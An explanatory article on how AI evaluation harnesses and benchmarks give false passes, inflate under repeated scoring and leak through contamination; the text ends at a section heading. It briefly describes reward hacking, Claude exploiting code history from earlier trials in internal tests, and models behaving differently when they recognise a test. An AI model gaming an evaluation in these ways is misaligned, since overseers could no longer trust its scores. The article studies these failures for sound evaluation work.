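# How reliable automated evaluation harnesses stay under repeated use, and how to re-test them

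## What is an evaluation harness, and what does a pass show?

An evaluation harness is software that runs a system through a set of tasks and determines whether the system passed. Researchers and companies use harnesses to measure AI models and, increasingly, agents, which are AI models that use tools such as a command line or a browser to work on a task over many steps. The result is usually a success rate, which researchers report in papers, leaderboards use to rank systems, and companies consult before releasing a product. Once a harness exists, running it again takes little extra work, so a team will put every new model and product revision through the same tasks.

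Much of the vocabulary for evaluation harnesses comes from software engineers, who faced the same difficulties long before language models existed. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) divides every test into four parts: an input, the program under test, its output, and a *test oracle*, which decides whether the output is correct. In an AI harness, the oracle is the scorer. It may be a line of code that compares two numbers, a suite of software tests, or a second language model that reads the work and returns a verdict (a model judge). A harness also provides an environment in which the system acts, and it combines the separate verdicts into one score.

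### From instruction to reported pass

SWE-bench is a benchmark, a public set of tasks with its own scoring, that tests whether a model can repair real software. To build it, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (*SWE-bench*, 2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code) from 12 popular Python projects. They selected the accepted ones that resolved a reported issue and changed the project's tests, then ran those tests before and after applying the human programmer's fix. They kept a task only if at least one test failed before the fix and passed after it. This left 2,294 tasks, each with the human fix as its reference solution. The filter shows that the tests can distinguish the broken program from one good repair, but it doesn't check whether they can distinguish good repairs from bad ones.

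One of the tasks comes from seaborn, a Python library for drawing statistical charts. The issue asks that PolyFit, a function that fits a curve to x and y values, handle missing values in either. The agent receives the text of the issue and a copy of the whole codebase, and it produces a patch, a file that lists the lines to change. The harness applies the patch inside a container, a sealed environment with a fixed version of the project, and runs two groups of tests. The first group failed before the human fix and should now pass. The second group passed all along and should still pass, which guards against patches that break something else. A short program, the parser, then extracts each test's result from the log. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) explains that the official scoring service counts an attempt as a failure if even one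 test fails. The published score is the percentage of tasks resolved.

A coding agent named IBM SWE-1.0 submitted a patch for the seaborn task, and the harness recorded a pass even though the patch does not fix the issue. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) traces the mistaken pass to the test. The test blanks out five whole rows of a table, so x and y lose their values in the same places, and compares the resulting curve with the curve for a table without those rows. The patch strips the missing values from x and y separately, then raises an error if the two columns have different lengths. In the test, both columns lose five values, so the lengths match and the curves agree. If only x has a missing value, the lengths differ and the function stops with an error instead of handling the gap.

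### False passes, false fails and repeatable mistakes

The seaborn verdict is a false pass, a pass given to work that does not meet the task's requirements. The opposite error is a false fail. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives an example from CORE-Bench, where the company's model Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42%. Among other faults, the scorer rejected the answer "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". After the researchers fixed the faults and gave the model a less restrictive set-up, its score rose to 95%. They made several changes at once, so it is not known how much of the increase came from fixing the scorer.

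The names "false pass" and "false fail" avoid a confusion over terms. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) calls a wrongly passed patch a false positive. *A Methodological Analysis of Empirical Studies in Quantum Software Testing* (2026) calls the same error a false negative, because it counts finding a fault as the "positive". *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues) defines the two properties formally, using a hypothetical ground truth that always gives the right answer. An oracle is *sound* if everything it accepts is correct by the ground truth (no false passes), and *complete* if it accepts everything that is correct (no false fails). In general, no oracle has both properties. Nobody can know the ground truth outside trivial cases, so in practice people estimate a scorer's error rate by comparing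 it with something better but still fallible, such as labels from careful human annotators.

In measurement theory, *reliability* is agreement between repeated measurements under the same conditions, and *validity* is agreement between a measurement and the thing it is meant to measure. A team can check reliability by running the harness twice, but checking validity requires some independent knowledge of the right answer. Because reliability takes less work to check, it is easy to check only that and treat the result as evidence of validity.

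In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran 2,160 simulated customer-service conversations and had a model judge assess each one twice. The judge repeated its verdict 98.2% of the time but agreed with the benchmark's own scoring, which compares the final state of the database with the correct state, on only 56.2% of conversations. The disagreement alone does not show which scorer is wrong, but human annotators confirmed 11 conversations in which the agent had made a change that company policy forbade, such as cancelling a reservation that did not qualify for cancellation. The judge passed 10 or all 11 of these, depending on the information it had. In the cancellation case, it worked from the conversation, which had ended politely and smoothly.

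Code that returns the same verdict every time can be just as wrong. Zhu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of validity. *Outcome validity* means that a pass indicates success at the task, and the seaborn test lacks it. *Task validity* means that a system can succeed if and only if it has the ability being tested. They found a failure of task validity in τ-bench, an earlier benchmark of customer-service agents. In some of its airline tasks, the agent should refuse a request, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket, and the scorer checks that the database has not changed. An agent that does nothing also leaves the database unchanged. When Zhu and colleagues ran such an agent, it passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o, and it would pass the same 38% on every repetition.

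### The oracle problem

To decide whether an output is right, a scorer needs a source for the right answer. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* illustrates this with a function that should return "true" for leap years. For 1900, it returns "false", which is correct because years divisible by 100 are leap years only if they are also divisible by 400. The test needs that rule from outside the program. A tester who remembered only the divide-by-four rule would set the expected answer to "true", and the test would then fail every correct program and pass every program with the same mistake, on every run.

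Testers call this difficulty the oracle problem. In *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, Cem Kaner treats oracles as heuristics, which help testers make decisions but sometimes point to the wrong one. Chen (2026) writes in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* that people in AI evaluation tend to forget this. They take the scorer as the definition of success, according to Chen, and so never test it, even though every test run uses it.

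A scoring fault inflated success rates in Chen's own audit. The scorer in τ-bench works out the correct final state by carrying out the reference actions in the database, and it never restores the earlier contents. Its first verdict is right because it records the agent's result beforehand. But Chen's harness scored each conversation separately after the session had ended, when the database already held the reference solution, so agents received credit for work the scorer had done. When Chen replayed the agents' recorded actions on a clean database, success over 4,320 runs fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. The drop ranged from 24 to 34 percentage points per agent, enough to change which one ranked first. The fault came from the interaction between Chen's harness and τ-bench, so it does not discredit scores from the benchmark's own runner. Still, the fault was not visible in the scores, even after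 thousands of runs. Exposing such faults takes a deliberate test of the scorer, such as fault injection, which means planting a known defect to see whether the check detects it.

### What ten passes are worth

A long record of passes can be strong evidence that a system is sound. Suppose a team tests 200 systems, half of them sound and half faulty. Sound systems always pass, and faulty ones pass 30% of the time. Then 100 sound systems and 30 faulty ones pass, so one pass raises the chance that a system is sound from 50% to 100/130, or 77%.

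The value of further passes depends on why the faulty systems pass. Write *q* for the chance that a faulty system passes all of its runs. The chance that a system with an unbroken record is sound is then

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × *q*) = 1 / (1 + *q*).

If a scorer passes a faulty system 30% of the time and its errors are independent across runs, a faulty system passes ten runs with probability 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million, so ten passes make it nearly certain that a system is sound. But if the scorer has a fixed blind spot that covers 30% of faulty systems, those systems pass every run. The chance that a faulty system passes all ten runs is then still 0.3, and ten passes are no stronger evidence of soundness than one.

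Real scorers may pass faulty systems for both reasons. The last column below shows the case where 10% of faulty systems fall in a blind spot and always pass, while the others pass by luck just often enough to keep the overall pass rate on a single run at 30%.

| Passes in a row | Independent errors | One fixed blind spot | A mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 77% | 77% |
| 2 | 92% | 77% | 87% |
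| 3 | 97% | 77% | 90% |
| 10 | 99.999% | 77% | 91% |

In the mixed case, repetition helps only up to a ceiling of 1 / (1 + *b*), where *b* is the share of faulty systems in the blind spot. A team cannot determine *b* from repeated passes alone.

Barr and colleagues describe the same limit in general terms, stating that repeating an uncertain oracle can give any desired level of confidence, provided that it does appreciably better than a coin toss on the work in question. In a blind spot it does worse than a coin toss, so repetition only makes the wrong verdict seem more certain.

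The faulty seaborn patch passes because of a blind spot in the tests, and since those tests are ordinary code in a fixed environment, it will pass however many times they are run. Using many different tasks instead of repeating one gives more independent evidence, though less than the number of tasks suggests, because tasks share components. Yu and colleagues found that parser faults had corrupted the lists of expected test results in 271 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a subset that human developers had checked. Most of those errors did not change a verdict, but an improved parser exposed 79 faulty patches that had counted as passes. Shared conditions can also cause many false fails at once. Anthropic warns that if several trials fail because the machine ran short of memory, they are not independent evidence about the agent.

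### Why a fixed suite stops finding faults

In practice, people fix the faults a harness exposes, so the system under test changes between runs, and this changes what a pass shows. The classic account is the "pesticide paradox", the first law in Beizer's textbook *Software Testing Techniques* (1990). It holds that every method of preventing or finding bugs "leaves a residue of subtler bugs against which those methods are ineffectual". This can happen even if bugs don't become resistant, because fixing the faults a suite can detect leaves only those it can't.

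The 200 systems show the effect. With a fixed blind spot, the harness exposes 70 of the 100 faulty systems on the first run, and their makers repair them. Now 170 systems are sound and 30 are faulty, so any one of them has an 85% chance of being sound. All 200 pass the second run, but a pass doesn't change that chance, because the harness can't detect the remaining faults and every system was certain to pass.

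Beizer adds that "test suites wear out" because programmers who get feedback on their bugs change their habits to avoid the kinds they know about. The better the feedback and the more responsive the programmers, the sooner the suite wears out. He grants that the software improves, but he expects its makers to then build something more complicated, with new faults. He warns of a firm that tests long and diligently, ships the release it trusts most, and sees it fail worse than any before. He presents this as a familiar story and gives no measurements, though the argument from selection holds without them.

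A benchmark for comparing systems reaches *saturation* when systems pass every task that can be solved, so it can no longer separate a good system from a better one. In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the full SWE-bench set. By January 2026 frontier models passed more than 80% of the Verified subset. When scores are close to the top, small scoring errors begin to matter more than differences in ability. Yu and colleagues found tests too weak to catch wrong patches in 26 of the 500 Verified tasks, or about 5%, which is more than enough to account for a two-point lead. Anthropic points out that a saturated suite can still serve as a regression test, where a fall from near 100% is a sign that something has broken.

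A success rate that tracks ability well can stop doing so once developers select and train systems to raise it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

Repeated use makes a harness less reliable in three ways. Information leaks out of it when developers use earlier scores to choose their next version, and when published tasks end up in the training data for new models. Information can also leak from one trial to the next. In some internal tests, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by examining the history of code changes left by previous trials.

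The systems under test also adapt to the harness. In Beizer's account, programmers adapted by learning from their mistakes. Training that rewards passes reinforces any behavior that earns them, which can include reward hacking. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task.

Finally, the surroundings of a harness change while its code stays the same. Some tests are flaky, meaning they both pass and fail on the same code, and outside services change without notice. Zhu and colleagues found that OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, has scorers that look for particular page titles and element names on live websites. If a site's owner redesigns the page, an agent that does the task correctly can be marked as failing.

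## How does repeated scoring on one test set inflate results?

A developer can learn a little about a test set from each score, without ever seeing the tasks. Adaptive reuse means using earlier scores on a test set to choose the next system to submit to it. This can inflate results even if the tasks stay secret and never enter anyone's training data. The possible size of this effect is easier to understand after a simpler case in which nobody adapts to the scores.

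### Submissions fixed in advance

The tasks in a test set are a sample from a larger population of possible tasks, and a system's true success rate is its rate over that whole population. A score on 500 tasks will miss the true rate by some amount, through the luck of the draw. Hoeffding's inequality limits how often a large miss can happen. The union bound extends the limit to several systems by adding up their separate chances of a miss. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give the combined result for *k* systems and *n* tasks:

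chance that any score is off by more than ε ≤ 2*k* × exp(−2ε²*n*)

For 95% confidence, set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve for ε:

ε = √( ln(2*k* / 0.05) / (2*n*) )

With 500 tasks and one submission, ln 40 is 3.69, so ε is √(3.69/1000), or 6.1 percentage points. With 100 submissions, ln 4000 is 8.29, so the bound on the largest error among the 100 scores is 9.1 points. Because the bound depends on the logarithm of *k*, 10,000 submissions raise it only to 11.4 points. The bound assumes that the tasks are independent draws, which is optimistic for tasks that come from the same dozen codebases.

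Choosing the best of many scores still inflates the result. If 100 systems can each solve half of all possible tasks, their scores on 500 tasks will scatter around 50% with a standard deviation of 2.2 points. If the scores vary independently, the best one will be about 55.6% on average, so reporting only that score overstates the system by about 5.6 points. This inflation is within the 9.1-point guarantee, and it grows very slowly as the number of systems rises.

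### How feedback breaks the guarantee

The union bound assumes that the list of systems was fixed before any were scored. If a developer instead follows a rule that turns each score into the next system, the bound has to cover every system the developer might have submitted. The first score on 500 tasks can take 501 values, so there are 501 possible second systems, 501² possible third ones, and so on. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) puts the number at (*n* + 1)^(*k* − 1) for *n* tasks and *k* rounds. After ten rounds on 500 tasks, the bound on the error is 24 points, compared with 7.7 for a fixed list. After 100 rounds it is 79 points, which is too large to be useful.

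A weak guarantee does not prove that scores go wrong. But Blum and Hardt describe an attack that makes them go wrong, for a test set of yes-or-no questions:

1. Submit *k* random lists of answers.
2. Record the score of each list.
3. Throw away the lists that scored below 50%.
4. For each question, submit the answer that most of the remaining lists give.

With 500 questions and 100 lists, about 50 lists score above 50% and are kept, and by luck they average about 51.8%. Each of these lists is right slightly more often than chance, and a majority vote combines these small advantages, so the final submission gets about 60% of the questions right. On new questions it would score 50%, because the attacker has learned nothing about how to answer them.

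The inflation grows with the square root of the number of submissions. The votes' shared lean toward the right answer grows in proportion to the number of votes, while their random scatter grows only with its square root, so the lean becomes larger relative to the scatter. Four times as many submissions give roughly twice the inflation. With 400 random lists, the final score is about 69%, an error of 19 points, compared with the 9.8 points allowed by the bound for 400 fixed submissions. Blum and Hardt prove that the bias is at least of the order of √(*k*/*n*).

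An analyst can get the same result without meaning to cheat. In *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues simulated a common way of building a classifier, a program that sorts records into categories. The analyst has 10,000 records for training and another 10,000 set aside for testing, called the holdout. Each record has 10,000 attributes. She keeps the attributes that correlate with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combines the strongest into one classifier. The labels were coin tosses, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. With 500 attributes, the classifier scored above 63% on the holdout, because checking each attribute against the holdout had built chance patterns in the holdout into the classifier.

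### Submission limits and rounding

Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions, limits how often a team can submit and rounds the scores it shows. When Blum and Hardt wrote, Kaggle rounded to five decimal places, which does little to prevent the attack. They prove that the attack works whenever the rounding is no coarser than 1/√*n*, which is 1.6 percentage points for the 4,000 labels in their simulation and about 4.5 points for a benchmark of 500 tasks. Rounding scores to steps of 4.5 points would also hide most real improvements.

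A limit on submissions reduces *k* directly and needs no assumptions about what developers do with their scores. But it also restricts honest competitors who want to refine their models, as Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016) point out in *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions*. Competitors may also evade the limit. *Data-Efficient Challenges in Visual Inductive Priors* (2025) reports that the organizers of a series of computer-vision competitions capped the number of evaluations and then saw some evidence that people were registering several accounts. The organizers could not prove it and took no action.

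Kaggle also divides each test set in two. Competitors see their scores on the public part while the competition runs, and the private part decides the final ranking. This protects the ranking but leaves the public scores open to inflation. A benchmark that runs for years has no closing date, so its organizers need a way to keep publishing accurate scores.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy is to publish less. Their algorithm, the Ladder, treats each submission as follows:

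1. Choose a margin in advance, for instance one percentage point.
2. Score the new submission without showing the result.
3. If it beats the best published score by more than the margin, publish it, rounded to the nearest multiple of the margin.
4. Otherwise, publish the old best score again.

A developer whose submission falls short of the required margin η learns only that it fell short. The best score can rise at most about 1/η times, however many systems people submit. This reduces the number of systems a developer might have reached from (*n* + 1)^(*k* − 1) to roughly (4*k*/η)^(1/η + 2), which makes the union bound usable again. With a well-chosen margin, the error of the best published score is at most of the order of (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3), so the bound again depends on the number of submissions only through a logarithm.

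The Ladder guarantees an accurate value only for the best system so far, so a developer can't use it to learn how much worse a failed idea was. This restriction makes the method possible because, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can accurately answer many more than *n*² questions about a dataset of *n* examples when each question may depend on earlier answers.

The guarantee is also much weaker at realistic sizes than the formula suggests. For 500 tasks and 100 submissions, Blum and Hardt's theorem bounds the error at about 42 points with 95% confidence, even with the best choice of margin. With 50,000 tasks, the bound is about 9 points. The theorem describes how the error grows as submissions accumulate, but the bound is too loose to use as an error bar on a leaderboard.

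In simulations, the Ladder did far better than its guarantee. Blum and Hardt used a version that sets its own margin, equal to the standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best. Under their attack, each new record makes the next random record less likely, so only about log *k* submissions reveal anything, and the published score stayed close to the true score. They also replayed 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition on predicting photo quality. The ranking barely changed, with a few swaps among the top ten. Little overfitting (fitting to the accidents of one dataset) had occurred in that competition, so the replay shows that the Ladder does little harm when a leaderboard is already reliable, but not whether it prevents overfitting.

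### Thresholdout

Dwork and colleagues designed Thresholdout for an analyst who wants many measurements, including measurements of things that did not work. She can use the training set freely but can reach the holdout only through the algorithm:

1. The analyst names a quantity, such as the accuracy of a classifier.
2. The algorithm computes it on both the training set and the holdout.
3. If the two values differ by less than a threshold plus some random noise, the algorithm returns the training value.
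4. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout value with noise added, and takes one unit from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

An analyst who has not overfitted the training set learns only that the two values agree. The noise makes the algorithm differentially private, which means that changing any single record in the holdout barely changes the probability of any answer. The answers therefore reveal little about particular records. Dwork and colleagues prove that someone who sees only such answers is very unlikely to find a quantity that looks good on the holdout only by chance.

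The number of holdout records needed grows with the logarithm of the number of questions, multiplied by roughly the square root of the budget. The analyst can therefore ask exponentially many questions relative to the holdout's size, as long as she overfits the training set far fewer times than the square of that size. On the coin-toss labels, Thresholdout with a threshold of 4 points prevented the false 63% score. When Dwork and colleagues made 20 attributes informative, the analyst still found a good classifier. They used less noise than the proof requires, so the simulations are evidence of how the method performs in practice but don't confirm the theorem.

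Thresholdout suits a team with a large public set of practice tasks and a hidden set of the same kind. It works less well if training has driven success on the practice tasks close to 100%, because the success rates on the two sets will then differ at almost every question, and each difference uses up some of the budget.

### Attacks that climb the Ladder

Chaibub Neto and colleagues found that an attacker could overfit the Ladder on small test sets. The attacker submits many models, each based on one attribute, and notes which one last changed the published score. The attacker then combines that attribute with each of the others, submits those models, and repeats the process. In one simulation with 120 records and no real signal, ten rounds brought the published error down to about 0.4, on a scale where guessing the average gives 1. Chaibub Neto and colleagues proposed making each published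 score less exact by averaging it over random resamples of the test data.

The majority-vote attack soon stops working against the Ladder because random submissions stop setting records. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) showed that an attacker who already knows the answers to some easy questions can keep the attack working. The attacker gets those questions wrong at first and then corrects a few with each submission, so that every random list beats the last one by enough to earn a published score. Hardt proved that this weakness affects every leaderboard that keeps any scores it publishes close to the actual ones, and that none of them can do better than an error of about 1/*n*^(1/3).

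His alternative, the Shaky Ladder, adds noise to both the comparison and the published score, which improves the rate to about 1/*n*^0.4. In his simulations, noise with a standard deviation of 3/√*n* mostly neutralized the attack. That is 3 points for a test set of 10,000 items, which an organizer might accept, but more than 13 points for 500 tasks, enough to hide most differences between competing systems.

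Most leaderboards now publish more than one number, which gives an attacker more to work with. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, studied benchmarks that report several criteria and let users choose how to weight them. A system that doesn't set a record on the overall score may set one under another weighting, so many more submissions earn feedback. For a fixed number of criteria, the number of tasks needed still grows only with log *k*. Once the number of criteria reaches the order of log *k*, the number of tasks needed grows with √*k*, which is as bad as answering every question in full. In the worst case, this holds even if the leaderboard reveals only which system is approximately the best.

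Allouah and Duchi also attacked archived results from four language-model benchmarks. Random answers would be useless there, so they built routers that randomly assign each prompt to one of two real models. The final router sends each prompt to the model that most of the successful routers chose. They split each benchmark's tasks into a part the attacker could reuse and a held-out part. They compared a leaderboard that reveals only new record totals with one that reveals a router's results for each task category, unless an earlier entry did at least as well in every category and better in one. A "false winner" ranks first on the reused part but not on the held-out part.

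| Benchmark | Score gap, totals only | Score gap, category results | False winners, totals only | False winners, category results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 3.9 points | 6.4 points | 56% | 93% |
| LiveBench | 7.2 points | 10.5 points | 76% | 88% |
| HELM Lite | 2.0 points | 4.6 points | 1% | 99% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 3.5 points | 11.9 points | 61% | 100% |

The score gaps are 90th percentiles over 250 trials, so most trials had smaller gaps. The final router did not rank first on the held-out tasks in any trial. The attack used 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on the others, far more than any honest team would send to a public leaderboard. When Allouah and Duchi added a margin like the Ladder's, requiring a record on HELM Capabilities to exceed earlier entries by more than half a point, false winners fell from 56% to 8.4% with totals alone, but only from 93%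 to 67% with category results.

### What happened on ImageNet and Kaggle

By the late 2010s, researchers had spent almost a decade improving image classifiers against two test sets. CIFAR-10 has small pictures in ten categories, and ImageNet has larger photographs in a thousand. If repeated scoring inflated results in ordinary research as much as it can in the worst case, much of the apparent progress would have been false. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested this by building new test sets. They returned to the original image sources, copied the original labelling instructions, and ran a wide range of published models on the new sets.

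Accuracy was 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 images and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet images. The drop could have come from adaptation to the old images, a difference in difficulty between the old and new images, or sampling error. With 10,000 new ImageNet images, sampling error could explain only about one point. To separate the other two causes, Recht and colleagues compared older and newer models. If adaptation had caused the drop, the newer models should have lost the most accuracy, because they came after more years of tuning on the old test set.

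The models with the highest original scores lost the least accuracy on the new test sets. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while a much weaker one, which used a technique older than modern neural networks, fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. Each extra point on the old test set went with about 1.7 extra points on the new one for CIFAR-10, and about 1.1 for ImageNet. The ranking of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues could also recover the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest of their candidate images, which suggests that accuracy fell because the new images were harder.

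The Kaggle evidence is similar. A 2019 meta-analysis by Roelofs and colleagues covered more than a hundred competitions and, as Allouah and Duchi summarize it, found little evidence of severe overfitting from ordinary leaderboard use. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) describes the meta-analysis's result similarly. Bönisch and Losaria (2025), in *Kaggle Chronicles*, reviewed 15 years of the platform and concluded that its users' models generalize well on average. However, Kaggle competitors know that hidden data will decide the prize, so they have a reason not to trust a small gain on the public part of the test data.

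A stable ranking does not prove that the scores are accurate. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models to measure what happens when developers break the rule against tuning hyperparameters on the test set. Hyperparameters are settings, such as the learning rate, that a developer chooses before training. For each of 40 combinations of model design and benchmark, they tried 30 random settings at a time and picked the best by its score on either a separate validation set or the test set.

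Choosing on the test set raised average reported accuracy in all 40 cases, by 0.1 to 2.8 points. In 35 of them, the gain was smaller than the normal variation between runs. When all the models had this advantage, their scores rose by similar amounts. One neighbouring pair swapped places on each of two benchmarks, and the winner never changed. When only one model at a time had the advantage, 18 of the 40 models overtook at least one rival. Fregonara and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Koleiev and colleagues, in which a single model deliberately tuned on the test set reached the top ranks of several drug-property leaderboards.

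Cheating equally on every model can therefore inflate all the scores without changing the ranking, so the stable ranking that Recht and colleagues found does not rule out some shared inflation. But the effect in these experiments, which never reached 0.2 points on CIFAR-10, was too small to explain drops of 11 points or more.

### Why the worst case did not appear

Blum and Hardt suggested that researchers behave like the Ladder without knowing it. If they respond only when a new model clearly beats the previous best, and ignore small differences among the models that don't, they leave most of the information in the scores unused. This is plausible for people who read papers and build on the winner. Allouah and Duchi's result limits how widely this explanation applies, because researchers in a field that follows many separate rankings have many winners to respond to.

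Mania and colleagues offered a different explanation and tested it on 66 ImageNet models. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with 62% expected for models with the same accuracies but independent mistakes. If two models give nearly the same answers, a lucky draw of images raises both scores. Testing another similar model therefore adds little chance of a misleading score, but the union bound still adds that model's full chance of one.

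They calculated how much the similarity between models helps. With 50,000 test images, the standard bound allows about 257,000 models of average accuracy before any score is likely to be off by more than one point. Accounting for similarity raises that number about fourfold. It rises to about 100 million if the images also split neatly into easy ones that every model gets right and hard ones on which mistakes are independent, an assumption that real models only roughly satisfy. All three figures apply to models chosen in advance. The corresponding result for adaptive choices requires a degree of similarity that nobody has measured across every model a developer might have tried.

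Reusing a test set may also inflate results less when each question has many possible answers. Feldman and colleagues (2019), cited in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, showed this theoretically for classification problems with many classes. A random guess among a thousand categories is almost always wrong, so scoring it gives little information about the right answers.

ImageNet's good record is partly due to the size of its test set. The attack with 100 random lists would gain about one point on 50,000 yes-or-no questions, compared with ten points on 500. Benchmarks for agents usually have hundreds of tasks, about a hundredth as many as ImageNet's test set has images, because each task takes a long time to build and run.

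### Private variants and automated search

Public results leave out most of the systems developers try. Chatbot Arena is a leaderboard on which visitors type a prompt and vote for the better of two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that its organizers had let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the one they chose. Meta tested 27 private variants in the month before it released Llama 4.

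Similarity between models does little to limit this inflation on Chatbot Arena, because each variant collects its own prompts and votes. Even two identical copies would get different ratings, whereas on ImageNet all models are tested on the same pictures, so chance affects them in similar ways. If 27 equally good variants had independent errors, the best rating among them would be about two standard errors too high on average. Some of the advantage of testing many variants is real, since the company may pick one that is better. But a rating that includes the votes used to pick the variant mixes that gain with luck, and readers who see only one entry can't correct for the other 26. The same problem arises when a team runs an unpredictable agent ten times on a fixed benchmark and reports the best run.

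Private tests also give a company prompts and votes to learn from. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% lifted its win rate on ArenaHard, a test set of similar prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. They recommend that the organizers publish every score, not let companies withdraw any, and limit each company to a few private variants at a time, such as three. The researchers submitted private variants of their own to measure the effect. Several of them have a stake in the outcome because they work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, though both rules would apply to Cohere as well.

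Automated search is a harder case than a human team, because a program can submit thousands of candidates and use every score, including tiny differences between failures, unless the harness reports only clear improvements, as the Ladder does. Similarity between candidates may still limit the inflation. Mania and colleagues found that 20 randomly chosen network designs from an automated search on CIFAR-10 matched on 97.5% of images, compared with about 94% if mistakes were independent at that accuracy. Search over prompts, tools and combinations of models can produce candidates that differ much more. Allouah and Duchi's routers differ by design. Having many possible answers to each question doesn't protect against them either, because the attacker only has to choose between two competent models and never has to guess an answer.

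Fregonara and colleagues measured small effects, but they used about the mildest kind of search, with 30 settings drawn at random and none chosen in response to another's score. They warn that methods that learn from earlier results, such as Bayesian optimization or manual tuning, could produce larger gaps. No study has yet measured how much detailed feedback inflates scores during ordinary language model development, and Allouah and Duchi leave that question open.

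A team that uses a score to choose among systems can still get an unbiased score for the winner by testing it once on tasks not used in the search. Results on those tasks become less reliable if people keep using them to choose systems. ARC Prize, an abstract reasoning competition, kept a private evaluation set of 100 tasks. By 2024 it had reported about 10,000 scores on them, as *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) recounts, and its organizers acknowledged the risk of overfitting. Even if every submission had been fixed in advance, the statistical guarantee would only be that the largest error in any score was at most 25 points.

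## What happens when a model has seen the test or recognises it?

A test set can mislead even the first time a developer uses it. The limits on repeated scoring assume that developers learn about the tasks only through scores, but a language model can see the tasks in other ways. Its training data may contain test questions, answers or hidden tests, which is called contamination. A developer may also train it on lookalike tasks, which imitate a benchmark without copying any item from it. A model that has never seen a task may still infer from the setting that someone is testing it, and behave differently as a result.

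Memorising a test and recognising one leave different evidence. A model that has memorised a question may be able to recite it, but a model may also recognise a test without knowing anything about the answer.

### Reciting the test set

Developers train a language model in two stages. Pre-training on an enormous body of text produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant or agent, often by rewarding success on tasks. Test items can enter the training data at either stage. Outsiders rarely see that data, so they have to look in the model's output for signs that it was trained on test items.

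The older detection methods can wrongly suggest that a model has seen a test. Researchers can measure how well the model predicts the text of the test questions, but a question may be predictable because it is simple. They can give the model the first half of a question and check whether it produces the second, but the first half may contain enough to work out the rest. They can also check whether accuracy falls on newly written questions of the same kind, but the new questions may be harder, as the new ImageNet pictures were.

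*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), by researchers at Xinxu AI and GAIR, describes a probe that gives the model no part of the items it is looking for:

1. Give a base model a few solved examples and one test question.
2. Turn off the signals that normally end an answer, so that the model keeps writing up to a fixed length.
3. Compare every further question it writes with the rest of the test set, leaving out the items it was shown.
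4. Count an item as leaked only if the full question, all its options or accompanying text, and the reference answer appear together.

The comparison ignores only capital letters and spacing, so a reworded question does not count as a match, nor does a different program that would pass the same tests. In one run, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base solved a problem from HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. It then wrote out the next four problems in order, with their reference solutions and a misspelling ("examble") from the original.

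The GAIR researchers ran the probe on four public base models and 20 benchmarks. The table shows the share of the test set that leaked for seven of those benchmarks.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview (Tencent) | MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| HumanEval+ (same problems, more tests) | 2.4% | 2.4% | 7.9% | 6.1% |
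| MBPP (programming) | 0% | 0% | 0.4% | 9.2% |
| OpenBookQA (basic science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA-Main (graduate science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| MMLU (57 subjects) | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.5% | 6.9% |

An exact match is usually strong evidence that the item was in the training data. WinoGrande, a test of ambiguous pronouns, is an exception. Its sentences come in pairs that differ by one word and have opposite answers, so a model that sees one sentence can produce the other. The four models each matched 12.6% to 14.4% of that test set, and the researchers do not treat those matches as leaks.

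The absence of a match proves much less than a match does. ERNIE reproduced the question text for 98.8% of HumanEval+, but only 6.1% of the items met the full rule, because the model also had to reproduce that dataset's own version of each solution. The length limit ranged from 256 tokens (word fragments) for MMLU to 4,096 for GPQA-Main, so a model could recite only a few MMLU questions per run. The probe also can't show how the items got into the training data, since carelessly copying public web pages and deliberately including the items would produce the same result.

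### Marking the leaked items wrong

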